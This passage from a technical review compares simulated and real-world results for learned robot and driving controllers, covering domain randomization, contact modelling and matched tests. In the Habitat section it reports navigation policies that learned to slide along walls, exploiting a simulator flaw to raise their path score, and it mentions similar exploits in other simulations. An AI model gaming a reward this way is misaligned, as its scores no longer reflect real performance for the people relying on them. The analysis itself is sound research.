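Simulators also can't apply the two rules exactly and stay fast. Real objects deform slightly where they touch. If a simulator treats them as perfectly rigid, the equations can have several solutions or none, as *A Transition-Aware Method for the Simulation of Compliant Contact with Regularized Friction* (2019) points out. *CLASH* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. One replaces the friction law with a linear version, in which friction may no longer point directly against the motion. The other softens the contact, which lets objects sink into each other a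 little. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such shortcuts are harmless for many tasks, and a well-calibrated soft contact can describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid one.

The simulated shape of parts can cause trouble too. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, fills in the hollows of any solid shape, so engineers have to build a hole from several pieces or describe it in another way. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) dropped a perfectly centred 16 mm peg into a slightly wider simulated hole. When the hole was modelled with any of three standard automatic methods at their default settings, the peg stopped on the rim or jammed. Two of the methods had left bits of wall inside the hole. Varying the friction during training can't correct a hole of the wrong shape, and *ConCent* (2026) describes the same limit for inaccurate contact structures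 in general.

### An arm that pushes a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained networks to push a puck to a random point on a table with a seven-jointed Fetch arm. About 25 times a second, each network received the state of the arm and puck and set new target angles for the joints. An attempt succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the chosen point.

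The researchers relied on domain randomization and did little to match the simulator to the real arm. They drew new values for 95 parameters in each simulated attempt. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5, each joint's damping from a fifth to twenty times its default, and each arm segment's mass from a quarter to four times its default.

They compared four kinds of network. One had a memory, one received its last eight states and actions, and two received only the current state. The simulated rates come from 100 attempts with randomized parameters, and the real counts were calculated from the published rates.

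| Network | Trained with randomization | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | yes | 91% | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Last eight states and actions | yes | 87% | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Current state only | yes | 83% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Current state only | no | 51% | 0 of 10 |

Peng and colleagues got the last network's 51 percent by testing it in a simulator with randomized parameters. It had trained with fixed parameters, where it presumably did much better. The simulated test was therefore already a warning, though a milder one than the result on the arm. Ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

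To find out which parameters mattered, the researchers retrained the network with memory and left out one kind of variation at a time. On the real arm, it then succeeded in

- 3 of 12 attempts without simulated sensor noise
- 5 of 17 with a fixed time between commands
- 13 of 27 with fixed puck friction
- 14 of 22 with fixed masses for the arm segments

There are too few attempts to rank these four reliably, but the drop from 25 of 28 to 13 of 27 with fixed friction is unlikely to be due to chance. Timing seems to have mattered at least as much, even though the randomization lengthened the 40 ms between commands by only 1 to 8 ms on average. Removing the variation in delay made little difference for the drone that flew through a tilted slot, but that team had measured the delay first.

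These tests show which kinds of variation the policy needed in training, but not what the simulator got wrong, because nobody measured the puck's real friction or corrected it in the simulator. The joints of the simulated and real arms also followed clearly different paths when the researchers sent them the same commands. Friction is therefore only one of several plausible contributors to the unrandomized network's failure.

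The network with memory still worked well when the friction changed. The researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily, and the arm succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. Memory probably helps because the first few pushes reveal how the puck responds. In simulation, the network with eight past states had done almost as well, so the 19-point difference on the real arm was hard to predict from the simulated results.

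### A hand that turns a block

A hand makes and breaks contact far more often than an arm pushing a puck. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, whose motors move its five fingers by pulling tendons. Each time the block came within 23 degrees of the target orientation, the network received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 rotations. The table compares 100 simulated trials with 10 real ones.

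| Task | Median, simulated | Median, real | Mean, simulated | Mean, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked by motion capture | 50 | 13 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Block, with the wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| Block, tracked by cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 15.2 |
| Eight-sided prism | 30 | 5 | 29.0 | 7.8 |

If every rotation were equally risky, the means for the first task would imply a failure rate per rotation of about 0.6 percent in simulation and 5 percent on the real hand, roughly eight times as high.

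The simulator applied torque directly to the joints instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated the fingers and the block as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues made up for some of this with domain randomization and added effects such as delays, small random pushes on the block, and backlash, the slack a motor must take up before a finger moves. In trials on the real hand, removing either the added effects or the randomized physics from training cut the median from 13 rotations to 2, and removing all randomization cut it to 0. Leaving out only the sensor noise lowered it to 8.5. The median was 3 or 3.5 for networks without memory.

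The researchers also describe faults that no setting in their simulator represented. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole. The hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a sphere, perhaps because the researchers hadn't randomized rolling friction or because screw holes disturb a rolling object more. In trials with the cameras, wiping the object with a sticky cloth between runs helped by removing debris from the hand. The hand broke repeatedly, most often at the wrist joint that carries the greatest load, and repairs often changed how it behaved. The most common failure was dropping the block while that joint tilted the hand down. Locking the joint more than doubled the median number of consecutive rotations on the real hand, although both versions had reached the maximum of 50 in simulation.

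### The same hand a year later

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that when OpenAI retested the old network on the real hand, its median had fallen from 13 rotations to 2. They suggest that changes to both the hand and the simulator were responsible, but the physical setup is the more likely cause, because changing the simulator can't affect how an already trained network performs on hardware. Since the first study, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips to improve their grip, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight, but nobody tested these changes separately.

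The team then trained new networks and compared two ways of choosing the randomization ranges. The first used the hand-chosen ranges from 2018. The second, automatic domain randomization, started from a single set of measured values. It repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its range and ran the network there. It widened the range if the network averaged at least 20 rotations and narrowed it if the network averaged 10 or fewer. The team tested each network in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

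| Network | Mean, simulated | Median, simulated | Mean, real | Median, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 network, retested | 33.8 | 50 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 50 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New, automatic ranges, equal training time | 40.5 | 50 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 50 | 32.0 | 42 |

All four networks had a perfect median in simulation, but their medians on the real hand ranged from 1 to 42. The second network even had a higher mean in simulation than the third, which did far better on the real hand. The simulated trials used the manually chosen ranges, so they tested the second network under the conditions it had trained for.

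When a real robot finger bends, the joint nearer the palm moves before the outermost one, but the old simulator bent both by roughly the same amount. After Akkaya and colleagues corrected this and recalibrated the simulated joints, the real hand's median on a simplified Rubik's cube rose from 5 face rotations to 15.5. This is good evidence that errors in the simulated fingers, and not just in friction and contact, had been limiting the hand.

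The full Rubik's cube was harder to simulate because its 26 pieces rub against one another. With perfectly sharp edges, the simulated cube jammed too easily, so the researchers bevelled each edge by about 1.4 mm. They matched the other properties only roughly and relied on automatic randomization to cover the remaining differences. A conventional program worked out the moves, and the network had to carry them out. In ten trials from a fixed scramble that took 43 steps to solve, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported its face angles, the best network completed at least half of the steps six times and all of them twice. When cameras also had to estimate the face angles, it got halfway twice and never finished.

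### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes how researchers have since trained hands to turn unfamiliar objects while facing downward and pairs of hands to twist lids off bottles. Recent assembly studies offer clearer comparisons because it is easy to tell whether a peg is in its hole.

The largest drops appear in *CoRMA* (2026), where Wang, Wen and colleagues tested two methods on the same arm. FORGE, an earlier method, uses force measurements to guide assembly. CoRMA adds a network that uses recent forces and movements to estimate whether the part is free, touching, sliding into place or jammed.

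| Task | FORGE, simulated | FORGE, real | CoRMA, simulated | CoRMA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 79 of 80 | 3 of 24 | 48 of 80 | 11 of 22 |
| Meshing gears | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 74 of 80 | 13 of 20 |
| Threading a nut | 54 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 73 of 80 | 16 of 27 |

FORGE lost 68 to 86 percentage points on the real robot, and CoRMA lost 10 to 32. On the peg and the gears, FORGE did better than CoRMA in simulation but worse on the robot. But FORGE was designed for a different arm, and the team had to adapt it to theirs. In the real trials, they also added an error of about 3 mm to the target position to imitate the inaccuracy of a camera. The drop therefore reflects more than the effect of contact, and it may overstate how badly FORGE does on its original arm.

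Bronars and colleagues trained a robot arm to insert pegs using only the sensors in its joints. In simulation, it succeeded almost every time on shapes like those in training. On the real robot, it inserted such pegs in 73 to 80 percent of trials. When three pegs outside the training range are also counted, it succeeded in 173 of 237 trials (73 percent). It succeeded in 66 percent of trials with a peg that had only 0.5 mm of clearance on each side.

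*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, reports a much smaller gap, with 93.3 percent success on real hardware over four assembly tasks, 2.7 points below simulation. Their method, PACE, assumes that joint readings differ less between simulation and reality than camera images and force measurements do. It trains the network to extract information from images and forces that helps predict joint movement, which filters out constant differences such as lighting or a biased force sensor. Much of the gap in the methods they compared against may therefore have come from differences in sensing.

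In *Tac2Real* (2026), a robot inserted a peg by touch in 55 of 60 trials after training in a simulator that models how the soft fingertip deforms. A policy trained in another touch simulator, TacSL, succeeded in only 15 percent of real trials, although it had done better in simulation. The paper attributes this to a large difference between how the fingertip deformed in simulation and on the real robot.

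Everyday manipulation shows gaps of similar size. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than on real hardware. In 57 of the 67 episodes where the outcomes differed, the simulated attempt succeeded and the real one failed. One policy put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. By Coulomb's law of friction, the force needed to slide a bin is proportional to its mass, and the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot pushed it aside more easily.

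Contact isn't always the main problem. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot to take over a surgical retractor from a surgeon's hand. Across eight versions of the system, the robot grasped the retractor in 80 to 96 percent of simulated attempts and 22 to 90 percent of real ones. Removing a step that marks the instrument in the camera image lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and 68 on the real robot.

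Across these studies, the gap between simulation and hardware ranges from less than 3 points to 86, with many results between 10 and 30. Peng and colleagues' best policy lost only 2 points in 2017, but pushing a puck to within 7 cm of its target is much easier than fitting a peg with a millimetre of clearance.

### No verified arm on hardware

No one seems to have published a hardware test of a formally verified learned controller for a robot arm or hand. Related work covers mobile robots. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), for instance, presents a method for proving the safety of a robot that steers by LiDAR.

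Network size is one obstacle to verification. OpenAI's cube network has 13.9 million parameters, about 700 times as many as the racing car's largest network. Contact is another obstacle, because each point of contact can be open, sticking or sliding, and reachability analysis has to follow every combination that the model allows. Even five fingertips with one contact each allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations at any instant. If we know only that μ lies between 0.45 and 0.50 for the puck in the earlier example, the computed set after one second must include every sliding distance from 0 to 12 cm.

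Statistical verification avoids this difficulty but still depends on the simulator. FORGE meshed the gears in all 80 simulated trials. If those trials were random draws from a stated distribution and the team had fixed the policy beforehand, they would be enough to certify, with 99 percent confidence, that the policy fails in at most 5.6 percent of scenarios. On the real arm, the policy failed in 15 of 20 trials.

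## Cars and wheeled robots whose simulated test results did not carry over

The studies of robot arms mostly compared a success rate in simulation with one on hardware, which doesn't show whether the same tests failed in both. If a controller fails 10 of 100 tests in simulation and 10 of the same 100 on the real machine, the success rates match even if no single test failed in both places. Simulated success rates can also all be wrong and still help engineers choose between controllers. If every rate is 20 percentage points too high, the best controller in simulation is still the best in reality.

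To tell these possibilities apart, researchers run matched tests, which put a machine in the same situation in simulation and in the real world. The cases below involve a full-size car, small camera-driven cars and an indoor robot. Their controllers were validated in simulation, without a proof or a statistical certificate.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo uses deep neural networks to detect obstacles in LiDAR data, then predicts how the obstacles will move and plans the car's path. The paper mentions neural networks only for detection, so the test covers a driving system with a learned part rather than a single learned controller.

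The team described the test in Scenic, a programming language that defines a driving situation as a probability distribution. The car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car starts, walks 4 to 7 m, and then hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The safety property, written in temporal logic, requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart at all times. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from its sides.

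The word "formal" in the paper's title refers to these precise descriptions. A program called VerifAI searched for failures by simulating 1,294 randomly chosen versions of the scenario in a detailed virtual copy of a test site in Concord, California. About 2 percent violated the property.

Fremont and colleagues chose seven versions to repeat on the real site, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2). Three had passed, but their timings were similar to those of versions that failed (M1 to M3). The other two had passed, as had all the versions with similar timings (S1 and S2). The distances below are the smallest in each run, and a run is unsafe if the distance is 2.5 m or less.

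| Version | Distance in simulation | Distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

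The simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5 percent), including F1's first run, in which the car hit the dummy. The simulated passes held in 14 of 15 runs (93.3 percent). If all 23 runs were independent, a difference in failure rates this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. They aren't fully independent, because they repeat only seven versions, but the simulator was clearly of some use in finding real failures.

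### Why four track runs came out differently

The most worrying disagreement was in M3's first run. The car had stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data and concluded that Apollo's planner had kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. M3's simulated distance was larger than S1's, so no one could have identified M3 as the riskier test from that distance alone.

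The other three disagreements are simulated failures that didn't recur, in two runs of F1 and one of F2. The paper lists general differences that could be responsible, including the car's starting position, its dynamics, sparser LiDAR data in simulation, and the different computers running Apollo. It doesn't diagnose the disagreements individually.

The timing of the dummy is another possible cause. The platform couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. An error of half a second would shift the dummy by 0.5 m. F1 had missed the safe distance by only 0.27 m in simulation, so a small shift could turn it into a pass. That shift wouldn't directly produce the 6.19 m of F1's fourth run, but it could change whether Apollo waited or went.

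Fremont and colleagues also suspect that planning caused four of the six failures that recurred on the track. They attribute another to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attribute only the collision to the learned part, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

Repeating a version on the track often changed the result. F1 was unsafe in half of its runs, so even a perfect simulator could have predicted only its probability of failure. Apollo also varied in simulation. The car took slightly different paths when the team simulated the same run five times, although the simulator was deterministic.

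The team also measured how far the simulated paths were from the real ones. It simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings from the track, and compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric. This metric gives the worst deviation between two timed paths, so a difference of 1 m at one point, or a constant delay of 1 second, counts as 1. The average deviation between real and simulated paths ranged from 5.1 to 10.9, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among the repeated simulations.

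If engineers could show that the deviation between simulation and the real car was small enough, they could carry a guarantee from one to the other. Here even the smallest deviation exceeded 3.45 m, the largest margin above the safe distance in any of the seven simulated versions. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough for such guarantees.

### Learned steering with damaged camera images

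In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested a small car steered entirely by a neural network. They used the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model with a camera, on an 11 m track and in a simulated copy of it. They tested three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which learn to steer by imitating a human driver.

Each design had one network trained on 30 simulated laps and another trained on 30 real laps. The study therefore shows whether tests of a simulated car predict the behaviour of a real car with the same design, but not what happens when a single network moves from simulation to hardware.

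All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The researchers recharged the real car's battery whenever the voltage fell below 11.8 V, because driving got worse at lower voltages. The distributions of steering commands in simulation and on the track were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position in the lane differed, which comparing only the networks' outputs would not have revealed. The real car drove less smoothly, perhaps because of noisier images and a delay between command and movement that the simulator lacked.

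The researchers then altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths. With three designs, this gave 285 pairs of one-lap tests. The table shows the number of laps in which the car never left the road.

| Damage to the image | Pairs of tests | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
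| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The overall pass rates are close, at 31 percent in simulation and 28 percent on the track, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The simulated pass rates were much too high for changes in brightness and colour, and somewhat too low for lower image quality.

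The failures were also more severe on the real track. The simulated car left the road and recovered in 45 tests, and left it without recovering in 152. The real car left the road and recovered in 15 tests, and did not recover in 191. Stocco and colleagues scored the severity of each test by whether the car recovered and how early it left the road. The score was the same in 165 pairs of simulated and real tests (58 percent), worse on the real track in 76, and worse in simulation in 44.

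By the researchers' count, 61 of the 86 tests that passed in simulation (71 percent) also passed on the track. Their breakdown by type of damage gives 88 simulated passes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Combining the two counts suggests that about nine in ten tests that failed in simulation also failed on the track. This is higher than the 62.5 percent for the Lincoln, but 72 percent of all the real tests failed, so most simulated failures would have matched a real one by chance.

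The pattern reversed with adversarial images, which caused more failures in simulation than on the real track. Stocco and colleagues computed a small disturbance to push the steering to one side and added it to the camera images, either throughout the lap or only near a curve. The simulated car completed the lap safely in 4 of 36 tests and the real car in 14. The result was never worse on the real track. They suggest that natural noise in real images, which the simulated images lack, weakens the attack.

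Each pair consisted of one simulated lap and one real lap, so some of the disagreements may come from ordinary variation between runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain the drop from 18 passes to 7 with altered brightness and colour, but it could easily explain the smaller differences in the table.

### A robot that learned to slide along walls

In most of the earlier cases, effects missing from the simulator made the real machine's task harder, but the controller had not learned to rely on their absence. Training can also produce a controller that depends on a simulator's mistakes, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it would work on a real machine.

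In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found such a case in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along it. Many video games use the same rule because it makes characters easier to steer. If the simulator cancels only the movement into the wall, a 25 cm step that meets the wall at 30 degrees still takes the robot 22 cm along it.

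The scoring made sliding even more attractive. It rewarded a robot for reaching its goal and for taking a short path:

score = success × (length of shortest possible path / length of path taken)

where success is 1 or 0 and the ratio can't exceed 1. For each step, Habitat measured the straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through an obstacle. Policies learned to press against obstacles and slide around them, which produced paths shorter than any a real robot could drive. A real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact, so the same command leaves it stuck against the wall.

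Kadian and colleagues mention similar exploits in other simulations. Simulated creatures evolved to be tall and fall over instead of learning to walk, and hide-and-seek players in OpenAI's simulator "surfed" on top of obstacles. Running more tests in the same simulator wouldn't expose such a trick, because it works there every time.

### Ranking nine navigation policies

Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies with different camera inputs and simulator settings to measure how well the Habitat simulator predicted real performance. They tested the policies on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that receives camera images and its position relative to the goal. Each command moves the robot 25 cm forward, turns it 30 degrees or stops it. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 20 cm of the goal.

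The team placed cardboard obstacles in a room in three different layouts and made a 3D scan of each. Every policy drove five routes per layout, three times in the room and three times in the scan, for 810 runs in all. The real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

The researchers then kept the policies and their real results fixed while varying the simulator settings, turning sliding on or off and changing the amount of random error in the robot's movements. The simulated results best matched the real ones with sliding off and no movement error.

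| Agreement across the nine policies | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation between path scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by path score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The two correlations are Pearson coefficients, which measure how closely the scores follow a straight line, not how well the rankings agree. For the last row, ranking agreement can be measured directly with Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It rises from 0.50 to 0.72.

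The simulated and real success rates had such a low correlation at first because all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, so the simulated rates couldn't be used to rank those policies. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely.

Still, either simulator setting would have identified the best policy, which had the highest path score on the real robot (0.74), with sliding on (0.81) and with sliding off (0.70). Its lead over the next policies was only 0.01 with sliding on, but 0.06 with sliding off. The average path score was 0.57 on the robot, 0.67 in simulation with sliding on and 0.52 with sliding off, so turning sliding off replaced an overestimate with a smaller underestimate.

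The improvement in correlation reported in *Sim2Real Predictivity* may be overstated, because the team chose the settings using the same nine policies it then used to measure the result. With nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.84 could also reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Testing new policies in the changed simulator would give a fairer estimate. However, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) also found a large effect, for robot arms and hands. It reports the same coefficient as −0.475 for a standard benchmark and 0.895 for a simulation built to resemble the real set-up.

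It's less clear how much sliding hurt the real robot. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit it "fail disastrously" in reality. But only three of the nine policies trained with sliding on, and their average real path score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the other six. Those three also trained without movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

Sliding may help little in a room with a few cardboard boxes. In simulated homes and offices full of furniture, turning sliding off cut the average score of those three policies from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46. Tests of a real robot in furnished rooms would probably have revealed dependence on sliding more clearly, but the team didn't run them.

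### One learned driver, wrong in both directions

The simulated and real cars in the Donkey Car study had different networks. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) instead trained one DAVE-2 network on about 180,000 images based on recordings from a real Donkey Car and used it in every test environment. For comparison, they also tested a conventional driving program with no learned part, which finds obstacles with LiDAR and plans a path around them.

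The team tested both drivers in simulation, on the real car, and in two intermediate setups. In the first, the real car moved around the room while the driver received only simulated sensor data. In the second, known as mixed reality, the driver received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table gives the number of runs in which the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

| Driver and test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
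|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learned, obstacles at and after a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learned, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conventional, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Conventional, obstacles at and after a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Conventional, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

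Over its 13 runs, the learned driver succeeded 62 percent of the time in simulation and 77 percent in reality. These rates are fairly close, but five runs failed only in simulation and three failed only in reality, so no failure carried over. The 13 runs covered only three different tests, so the percentages mean little.

A plausible explanation for the false alarms is that the network was trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked too different. On a scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 0.93 for the mixed-reality images. In the unfamiliar room, the real background was not in the training images, but Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator hid this difference because its visuals stayed the same.

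For the conventional driver, they identified the cause more directly by bypassing the LiDAR detection and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The failures came from sensing rather than the car's motion, as with the F1/10 car in the corridor.

Given the same commands, the simulated car turned left in a circle with a radius of about 1 m, while the real car's circle had a radius of 1.8 m. But once the planner had the obstacle locations, the simulated and real paths differed by only 25 cm, because feedback corrected most of the error.

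Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as reality in all six tests, including those the simulator had missed. The car can also crash into simulated obstacles without damage. But this setup needs a real car, a room and a tracking system, so it can't replace thousands of simulated runs.

### Passes that still need a physical test

Few driving studies report the agreement between simulated and real results in enough detail to separate false alarms from missed failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 report pass rates or how often a human had to take over. The reviewers call for matched tests in both settings, with complete tables of how many passed in both, failed in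 both, or passed in only one.

Simulation can miss many real failures even if few simulated passes fail on the track, because most simulated tests pass. In the pedestrian scenario, about 2 of every 100 simulated versions failed. If 62.5 percent of those also fail on the track, that gives 1.25 real failures per 100 versions. If 1 in 15 of the other 98 fail, as in the track tests, that adds another 6.5. That rate is probably too high, since Fremont and colleagues deliberately included passes with timings similar to failures. But even if only 1 in 100 simulated passes failed on the track, they would account for more than 40 percent of all real failures, and engineers who repeated only the simulated failures on the track would miss them.

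Repeating every simulated pass on hardware would defeat the purpose of simulation, so Stocco and colleagues used the steering network's uncertainty to identify the doubtful ones. They ran each simulated image through the network many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the steering command varied. Of the 86 simulated passes, they selected the 42 with above-median uncertainty for physical testing. These included 21 of the 25 tests that failed on the real track. The other four failures were among the remaining 44 passes, and in each of the four the car left the track and didn't recover.

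## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases, including a type of quadrotor controller that never flew because simulation had shown how sensitive it was to delay. "Suggested" marks a cause the researchers proposed but did not test.

| Machine | Simulated evidence | Omitted effect | Result on hardware | Evidence for the cause | Repair that worked on hardware |
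|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1/10 racing car | Formal proof for most controllers | Laser rays lost on shiny walls | Hit walls | Covering the walls; deleting rays in simulation | Covering the walls (no better controller) |
| Cart-pole, first-stage controller | Statistical | Unknown | Did not stabilize (probably on hardware) | None | Training with noise, or for longer on a larger region |
| ANT-X quadrotor, residual policies | Statistical | Mismatch with the built-in linear controller (suggested) | Crashed | Contrast with the manufacturer's simulator | Networks without the linear controller |
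| Bebop, low-energy flight | Validation | Slowly changing pitching moment | Dived and overshot | Flight logs compared with the model | Live estimate of the moment |
| Bebop, racing | Validation | Motor response (suggested) | Lost nearly all its simulated lead | Flight logs compared with the model | None |
| Zurich quadrotor, rotor-level commands | Validation | Delay | Never flew | Varying the delay in simulation | Thrust-and-rate commands |
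| NF1 quadrotor | Validation | Motor current and heat | Flew accurately but overheated its motors | Commands and current measured in flight | New reward or smoothness penalties |
| Crazyflie Brushless, fastest circle | Validation | Unknown, probably not the battery | Strayed further than predicted | Replay of flight logs | None |
| Fetch arm with a puck | Validation | Probably friction and timing, among others | Failed every attempt | Leaving out one kind of variation at a time | Randomization and memory |
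| Shadow hand | Validation | Finger-joint motion and contact details | Dropped the block much sooner | Leaving out variations; correcting the simulated joints | Partial |
| Lincoln car with Apollo | Validation | Unclear | Came too close to a dummy | Replay of recorded data | None |
| Donkey Car, learned driver | Validation | Unfamiliar background (suggested) | Failed in a new room | Contrast with mixed reality | None |
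| LoCoBot | Validation | Real robots stop at walls instead of sliding | Success varied far more than predicted | Turning sliding off in the simulator | None |

Most of the known causes involve the parts that connect a controller to its surroundings, such as sensors, motors and radio links, or the air and surfaces that the machine touches. None is an error in the basic laws of motion. In NF1's case, the engineers' checks did not cover the damage.

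### Which errors wider ranges can cover

Domain randomization works best against a wrong parameter value, as long as the randomized range includes the true one. Ferede and colleagues tested this in simulation with their two racing drones, one of which has rotors that pitch it more than twice as strongly as the other's. Networks trained for one drone crashed on the other in at least 99.8 percent of runs, even when training varied every parameter by 30 percent. A network trained on ranges that included both drones crashed in 5.4 percent of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2 percent on the larger one.

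Randomization can also cover a state that changes over time, if the controller doesn't need to know its current value. Each network in that study made three real flights as the battery drained, the first on a full charge and the last on a nearly empty one. For each network that could fly the course, the number of gates passed varied by at most one across the three flights. The battery is also unlikely to explain most of the gap between simulated and real flights, since the gap was already there on a full charge.

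The controller needs a new input or a memory when the best command depends on the current value of a quantity, such as voltage, that its existing inputs don't reveal. A voltage reading helped the Crazyflie Brushless race faster, but it added almost nothing to the learned model of Lambert and colleagues, whose other inputs already reflected the voltage. None of the Bebop network's inputs indicated the missing moment. Ferede and colleagues gave the network an estimate of that moment because their equations couldn't represent the effect, and they didn't test whether training with random moments alone would have been enough.

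The racing car's sensor model had the wrong structure. Waite and colleagues separate measurement errors that change slowly from one state to the next from errors that jump. They call slowly changing errors "benign", even when they are large, such as those from a lighting change that affects every image similarly. They call jumps "adversarial", although no attacker is involved; for example, a laser ray may disappear at one angle and return at the next. In their experiments, the jumps disturbed control the most. Training with ordinary measurement noise, which amounts to a wider range around the correct distance, had not prepared the car's controllers for them.

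Engineers can randomize a delay only if the simulator contains one, and the Zurich group's training simulator had none. Kaufmann and colleagues also list a range of zero for the coefficients that convert rotor speed into thrust and torque, although their text mentions "thrust variations". They later attributed part of the error in real flight to an inaccurate thrust conversion, and a wider range might have helped reduce that error.

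Varying simulation parameters can address some contact errors but not others. Varying the simulated friction helped the Fetch arm push its puck, but no friction value reproduces a screw hole that catches the edge of a block, or finger joints that bend in a different order from the simulated ones.

Wider ranges of simulation parameters would not have fixed NF1's problem, because the motor commands already oscillated in simulation. The engineers had to change the reward. For the LoCoBot, the fix was to remove the simulator rule that allowed sliding, since a policy can exploit sliding at any setting of mass or friction.

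### How strong the evidence for each cause is

The strongest test of a suspected cause is to run the real machine without it. Ivanov and colleagues covered the shiny walls, and most of the crashes stopped. The Donkey Car team did something similar for its conventional driver by bypassing the LiDAR and supplying the true positions of the obstacles. Such tests are rare because experimenters can't remove the air around a drone or the friction in a robotic hand.

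Reproducing the failure in an amended simulator is easier and allows many more runs. It shows that an effect can cause the failure, but something else may have caused it on the hardware. The evidence is stronger when the amendment copies a fault recorded on the machine, as with the racing car's missing rays. The Zurich quadrotor's rotor-level policies have no hardware result for comparison.

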